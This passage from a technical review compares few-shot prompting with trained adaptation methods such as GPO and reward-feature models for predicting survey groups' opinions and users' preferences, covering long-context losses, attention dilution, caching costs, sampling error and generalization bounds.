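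The two best-scoring models lost at most six points on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, which is enough for more than 100 survey results. The losses matter more to someone who wants to use hundreds of results.

Guo and colleagues tested a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. They had GPT-4.1 write conversation histories for 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that came up in the conversations. They then lengthened the histories from 2,000 to as many as 247,000 tokens by adding conversations that revealed nothing about the user. At the end, the user asked for advice, such as where to stay in Japan. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it showed awareness of the user's preference, followed it and was helpful.

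In the main test of length, which went up to 142,000 tokens, ratings for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell significantly with every increase in length. Qwen3-235B's fell significantly on all three ratings only between 2,000 and 37,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's never did. The GPT-5 models followed preferences much better than these last two to begin with, so their ratings had further to fall, and the difference doesn't make Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more robust.

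The position of the preferences mattered as well as the length of the context. When Guo and colleagues kept the total at 142,000 tokens but put more distance between the preferences and the request, by moving most of the irrelevant conversations to the end, the GPT-5 models' ratings fell again. At the same length, adding one sentence that told the models to recall the user's preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as repeating the five most relevant exchanges just before the request. The models could evidently use the preferences but often didn't without a reminder. A few-shot survey prompt already tells the model to use the examples, so this failure should be less of a problem there.

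### Irrelevant text and relevant examples

Both studies lengthened the prompt with text that contained little or no information about what the model had to predict. Neither tested adding examples such as fifty more Nigerian results, which would lengthen the prompt but also add information about Nigeria.

Gu's explanation for the decline shows why the difference matters. Attention gives each token in the prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let n be the number of tokens, m the number of relevant ones, and a and b the average weights of a relevant and an irrelevant token before they are scaled to add up to 1. The share of attention that goes to relevant tokens is then approximately:

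Relevant share = m a / ( m a + (n − m) b )

If 100 tokens are relevant and each gets 50 times the weight of an irrelevant one, together they receive 85% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 4% in one of 128,000. Gu proves that this share shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows if the number of relevant tokens stays fixed. With the same weights, the share stays at 98% if half the tokens are relevant at every length.

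A prompt full of Nigerian survey results falls between these cases. For a new question about trade, five of the results may be closely related and 500 others, on religion or family life, much less so. Adding those 500 could dilute the influence of the five, although they still provide some information about the country's general outlook. The theorem also describes a single attention step with randomly drawn scores, whereas a trained model has many layers and can learn to concentrate on the relevant results.

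The closest evidence is from the tests with hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, where accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others. To separate the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of its content, researchers could compare three prompts containing survey results: 20 Nigerian results, 50 Nigerian results, and 20 Nigerian results plus enough unrelated text to match the length of the 50. If the padded prompt did worse than the 20 results alone, but the 50 results did better, then the added length would be harmful but the added information would outweigh the harm.

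### The cost of rereading examples

Unless the system stores the results of processing the examples, it must process them again for every new question, which takes more computation as the prompt grows. Predicting one country's answers to 500 questions means processing 3.4 million tokens of examples if the prompt contains 50 examples of 136 tokens each, and 136 million if it contains 2,000.

Costs like these already limit research. In Guo and colleagues' test at 142,000 tokens, the average request had about 147,000 tokens of input and fewer than 1,000 of output. Asking about all ten preferences of all 100 users takes about 147 million input tokens for one model in one setting. Guo and colleagues cite the expense as a reason for running most tests only once. Gu's benchmark contains 2,000 cases at each length up to 32,000 tokens but only 156 at each longer length, because of the computation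 required.

Caching removes much of the repetition. For each token in each layer, a model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses in attention when processing later tokens. If every prompt for Nigeria begins with the same examples in the same order, the system can store the examples' vectors and process only the new question each time. The 2023 few-shot prompt would allow this because its examples come before the question. Choosing the most similar examples for each question would prevent this reuse, since the beginning of the prompt would keep changing.

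The keys and values cached for the examples take up a lot of memory. Llama 2 13B needs about 0.8 megabytes per token, or 2.2 gigabytes for 20 examples, which is over 100 times the size of the small adapter that per-group fine-tuning produces. Newer models need less per token because several attention heads share the same keys and values, but Llama 3.3 70B would still need about 22 gigabytes for 500 examples, and each country needs its own cache.

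Retrieval can shorten the prompt if the selected examples replace the rest. Guo and colleagues instead added the five retrieved exchanges and their instructions, about 1,200 tokens in total, to a history that the model still had to process in full. A prompt containing only the retrieved part would have been less than 1% as long as the full one, but they didn't test this.

In-context fine-tuning requires more computation for longer prompts during training too. With 20 examples, each training prompt is about 20 times as long as the single question used in per-group fine-tuning, and caching doesn't reduce the computation because the weights keep changing.

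### Getting more from each token

Another response is to train models that learn more from the same amount of text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called sleep. After every 256 tokens, the model stops and reprocesses them one or more times to improve the stored keys and values, then continues at normal speed. The method keeps every token, so it doesn't shorten the prompt or enlarge the window.

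The researchers trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch, with and without sleep, and measured how well they predicted the end of a long stretch of unfamiliar computer code. A model that processed each stretch twice needed 2.10 times fewer tokens to match the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with about 16,000. A model that made four passes needed 2.39 times fewer. In a sentiment task with the labels "foo" and "bar", whose meaning the model could learn only from examples, the ordinary model gained less and less from additional examples, while the models with sleep kept improving. Few-shot prompting might therefore level off later in a model trained this way, but Lee and colleagues did not test opinions, and the reduction may not be the same for survey results as for code.

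Processing each stretch twice roughly doubles the time needed to read a prompt, so using half as many tokens saves almost no reading time. With four passes, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1.7 times as much reading. Training compute also rises in proportion to the number of passes. The researchers expect the method to be most useful when a model writes long outputs, but a survey prediction has a long prompt and an output of only a few percentages. Caching would help, because the model would make the extra passes over Nigeria's examples only once.

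An earlier version of sleep compresses the context by storing what the model has learned from a stretch of text in temporary weights. It then deletes the keys and values, so memory no longer grows with the number of examples. Its tests used only artificial tasks, and the models combined attention with another type of network.

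## What counts as an example, and what was used before the first one

Survey results each take up about the same amount of room in a prompt, but ten examples in one study can provide far more evidence about a group than ten in another. A crossing point also counts only the new group's examples, although methods such as GPO first train on thousands of results from other groups.

### Four kinds of example

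An example in a survey study of groups is usually one question with the share of the group that chose each option, while studies of individual users count single answers or choices between two replies. For instance, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, adapt a model to a new user with 10, 30 or 50 choices between two replies. The table shows the most that ten examples of each kind can contain if every survey question has four options.

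| Ten examples | What they contain at most |
|---|---|
| Questions with a group's full distribution | 30 independent percentages |
| Question-option pairs | The shares for two or three questions |
| One person's answers to questions | One of 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers |
| One person's choices between two replies | One of 1,024 possible patterns of choices |

In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues use artificial users who each like or dislike 13 features of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. That makes 8,192 kinds of user, and ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 of them. Ten examples may therefore be too few to learn one of these users' preferences but more than enough to match a country's opinions.

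Zhao and colleagues don't state whether an example on their Nigerian curve is a whole question or a question-option pair. They count pairs in their formal description of GPO, but whole questions when they describe few-shot prompting, per-group fine-tuning and in-context fine-tuning. In the instructions for their code, they name the few-shot setting eval_n_ctx_qs, apparently short for the number of context questions. Every method received the same number of examples, so ten examples on the curve probably means ten questions for all of them.

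GPO's training settings fit this reading. Training used between 10 and 100 context samples, yet the Nigerian score rose with fewer than ten. If both figures use the same unit, the score improved outside the range covered in training. If the training range counts pairs and the curve counts questions, three four-option questions already supply 12 pairs, which is within the training range. But this evidence is weak, because the published algorithm allows training with as few as one context point.

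If the curve instead counts pairs for GPO and questions for prompting, GPO's ten examples amount to only two or three questions. So GPO's crossing point could be lower, but not higher.

### The answers behind each percentage

Sampling error affects the context examples as well as the distributions used for scoring. In a simple random sample of n respondents, the standard error of a share p is:

Standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

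For a share of 0.40 and 100 respondents, the standard error is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Fifteen such questions combine 1,500 answers, compared with 12 for a single user with 12 context questions. If survey weighting makes 100 respondents only as informative as 50, the standard error rises to 0.07. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many respondents each group had.

Anyone commissioning a new survey has to choose between more questions and more respondents. The formula used earlier for redundant examples can show the trade-off once it includes sampling error. Let λ be the part of the variation in the observed shares that reflects real differences between countries. With m questions, a correlation of r between each answer and the one to be predicted, and a correlation of ρ among the answers in the prompt, the best linear prediction explains:

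R² = m r² λ / (1 + (m − 1) ρ λ)

The table divides 1,500 answers in four ways. It uses r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4 as before, and assumes that true shares average about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across countries. All these values are invented.

| Questions | Respondents per question | Standard error | Differences between countries explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.013 | 25% |
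| 5 | 300 | 0.028 | 47% |
| 15 | 100 | 0.049 | 56% |
| 150 | 10 | 0.155 | 61% |

The same 1,500 answers can count as one example or as 150 examples of ten answers each, and here the 150 noisier examples are more useful. The calculation assumes that each question goes to different people. If the same ten people answered all 150 questions and were unusual for their group, they would distort every share, and asking them more questions wouldn't correct that.

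Neither the 2023 few-shot prompt nor GPO's tokens include the sample size, so both methods receive a share based on ten people in the same form as one based on a thousand. A method trained across groups can at least learn how much weight to give a typical share. If the training shares came from large samples and the new group's come from small ones, it will give the new ones too much weight.

### What other groups contributed

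GPO trained on 80% of the 22 US groups, or about 18 groups. With 500 questions per group, the training data contained 9,000 distributions. Divided among the four remaining groups, that is 2,250 distributions per new group, compared with the 15 or 20 examples that came from each new group itself. If the same module served 1,000 new groups, the training data would amount to 9 distributions per new group.

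The split was less lopsided in the test on individual users. About 600 people with 30 answers each supplied 18,000 training answers for about 900 new people. That is 20 per new person, still more than the 12 answers each new person contributed. Other trained methods used more data. Suh and colleagues trained on about 70,000 distributions to predict groups' opinions without any examples from those groups, and Singh and colleagues trained on over a million invented choices to adapt to users from four or eight examples.

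If the questions come from a published survey, this data is free to reuse, but for a survey on a new subject, someone might first have to collect answers from many other groups.

Prompting also relies on earlier data, since the language model learned from an enormous amount of text. But GPO takes its embeddings from the same model, so both methods rely on that data.

Suppose a per-group method needs 100 questions to match GPO's performance with 15. GPO then saves 85 questions for each new group, and after 106 groups the savings exceed the 9,000 distributions it trained on. GlobalOpinionQA has enough countries (138) for savings on that scale, but the 22 US groups are too few unless the training data isn't counted.

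### Answers used to decide when to stop

Deciding when to stop training uses validation answers that appear in neither the context nor the final score. Choosing a learning rate also requires known answers. Zhao and colleagues don't say which groups supplied the validation answers.

For GPO and in-context fine-tuning, the validation answers could have come from the training groups, so none would be needed from the new group. A model fine-tuned only on Nigeria needs Nigerian answers for validation, unless the researcher uses other countries to set the length of training in advance. If validation used 20 additional Nigerian questions, a model reported as using 15 examples would have used 35, while few-shot prompting used only 15.

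Using the test questions for validation would also inflate the score. If the measured scores of ten equally good stopping points varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.007, the best of the ten would score about 0.011 too high on average. GPO's score varied by that standard deviation between runs with 80% of the US groups. An error of 0.011 is small compared with GPO's estimated lead of 0.06, but it is more than half the size of some differences in the tests of GPO's design.

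### More training groups

GPO's scores with Alpaca 7B show how it performed when training included more groups. The group counts are rounded, and the country scores come from the table that apparently covers GlobalOpinionQA.

| Share of groups in training | US groups: training / test | US score | Countries: training / test | Country score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 / 13 | 0.920 | 6 / 8 | 0.798 |
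| 60% | 13 / 9 | 0.926 | 8 / 6 | 0.820 |
| 80% | 18 / 4 | 0.946 | 11 / 3 | 0.799 |

Doubling the number of US training groups cut the distance to a perfect score by about a third, from 0.080 to 0.054. For countries, the score rose to 0.820 and then fell to 0.799, but with three runs per score, the fall is not statistically significant.

The test groups changed along with the number of training groups, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding training groups. With 80% of the countries in training, the score depends on just three countries, which may have been hard to predict. The standard transformer that Zhao and colleagues tested beside GPO also scored lower at 80% than at 60%, which fits this explanation. Similarly, the last four US groups may have been easy to predict. A better test would keep the same test groups and add training groups a few at a time.

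### New groups unlike the training groups

A larger training set is also more likely to include a group closely related to the new one. If the researchers drew groups at random and Republicans were in the test set, the chance that conservatives were in training was about 43% with nine training groups and 86% with 18. If Nigeria was in the test set, the chance that Egypt, the only other African country in the sample, was in training rose from 46% with six training countries to 85% with 11. Some of the benefit of more training groups may therefore come from these related groups, and a new group without any would not get that part of the benefit.

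Zhao and colleagues did not deliberately test GPO on groups unlike those in training. They give an encouraging example, a question about concern over climate change. With 15 context examples, GPO correctly raised the share for the first option when it adapted to Hindus, while the persona-prompted models did not change their predictions correctly. But one selected question is weak evidence. Training on the European and North American countries and testing on Nigeria, Egypt and India would be more informative.

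### More people or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues examine mathematically how much training data an adaptable reward model needs. Their model represents a user as weights on shared features, as LoRe and PReF do. Their error bound treats the number of raters (the people who supply training choices) separately from the number of choices each rater makes.

The bound limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the whole population. With K for the number of raters, n for the examples per rater, and δ for the accepted probability that the bound fails:

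Gap ≤ (1 / 3K) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g K ( V_within / n + V_between ) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss runs from 0 to 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies among one rater's examples, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. More examples per rater reduce only the V_within term, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero, however many examples each rater supplies.

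The table applies the formula to 9,000 examples, with δ = 0.05 and invented variances of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them.

| Raters | Examples per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.301 |
| 18 | 500 | 0.162 |
| 180 | 50 | 0.029 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

If we treat each group as a rater, the second row matches the dimensions of GPO's largest US training set. Asking those 18 groups more questions would barely change the bound, but adding results from more groups would lower it a great deal. These figures are upper limits, so GPO's real gap may have been well below 0.16. They also apply to a model fixed in advance. A second bound covers models chosen by training and grows with the logarithm of the number of distinct models that training could produce.

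The theory assumes that raters are independent random draws from the same population as the new users. The survey groups don't meet this assumption, because the US groups share members and Zhao and colleagues chose the 14 countries to span several continents. Overlapping groups provide less variety than the same number of independent ones. The bound also applies to the population average, so a model can satisfy it and still do badly for one unusual group.

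According to the analysis, adaptation can also be a disadvantage. If everyone has the same preferences, a model that can distinguish between users may need more data than a shared model and can't end up more accurate.

In experiments with 60,829 training examples, accuracy on 500 new artificial users rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. Given ten choices from a new user, the reward-feature model correctly predicted about 70% of the user's other choices. Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices in a prompt, and neither did better than chance. In this test, the trained model therefore needed at most ten choices to outperform prompting.

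However, the test favored the trained model, because the new users came from the same random process as the raters, and a language model's knowledge of people doesn't help it predict that someone likes adverbs and dislikes synonyms. When features were learned without distinguishing between raters, adapting them to each user was about as accurate as using a shared model. The training data therefore needs to record who made each choice, however many choices it contains.

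Another experiment is closer to adapting to groups because its users were eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on the preferences of many people. The researchers trained on all but one of them and adapted to the last with 50 choices. The reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases, so seven or nine training "raters" can be enough for some benefit. But the researchers had removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which left the cases where adaptation can help most.

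### How varied the training groups must be

Adding groups helps less if they all differ in the same way. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, sets out to explain why some studies find that personalised models beat shared ones and others don't. The answer proposed is a condition on user diversity, again for models in which each user has weights on shared features. The users' weights must cover every direction in which a change to the features could alter the best response for someone. Write λ for a user's list of weights. The condition holds if this matrix has full rank, meaning that the users' weights vary in every direction:

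G = average over users of λ λᵀ

If there are two features, one for religious questions and one for trade, three training groups with weights of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) differ only on religion, so the matrix of their weights has a rank of one instead of two. Adding 100 more groups with no weight on trade wouldn't change the rank, but adding one group with weights of (1, 1) would raise it to two. Six training countries can cover at most six directions, however many questions they answer.

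Kang measures performance by regret, the total reward lost by recommending something other than a user's best response. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learning method's regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Without that condition, according to the theorem, worst-case regret for a broad class of methods keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of shared features, that the set of users is fixed and finite, and that each user's best response beats every alternative by a minimum margin. Under these assumptions, the claim that diversity is necessary looks doubtful. If no user gives weight to trade, an error in the trade feature changes nobody's scores. Because of the minimum margin, two models with nearly identical scores must recommend the same responses. So the diversity condition seems always to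 hold, in which case the theorem about growing regret would apply to no cases. That would also explain why the main theorems on data collected in advance don't list diversity among their assumptions.

Kang's simulations don't settle the matter, because the online test covers only a case where the condition holds. They also use far more data than a few-shot setting. With ten users, the last wrong recommendation came after about 103,000 comparisons in one run and 380,000 in another, or roughly 10,000 and 38,000 per user.

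A lack of diversity among the training groups is a problem for a new group. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume a fixed set of users. Suppose the new group's weights are (1, 2). Training on groups that differed only on religion taught the model nothing about the trade feature, and adapting to the new group changes only the weights, not the features, so more context examples can't help. GPO doesn't use a fixed list of features, but it must still learn from its training groups how answers to different questions are related. A language model may have read a great deal about trade, so few-shot prompting could do better on such a group however many examples both methods receive, in which case the trained method would have no crossing point.
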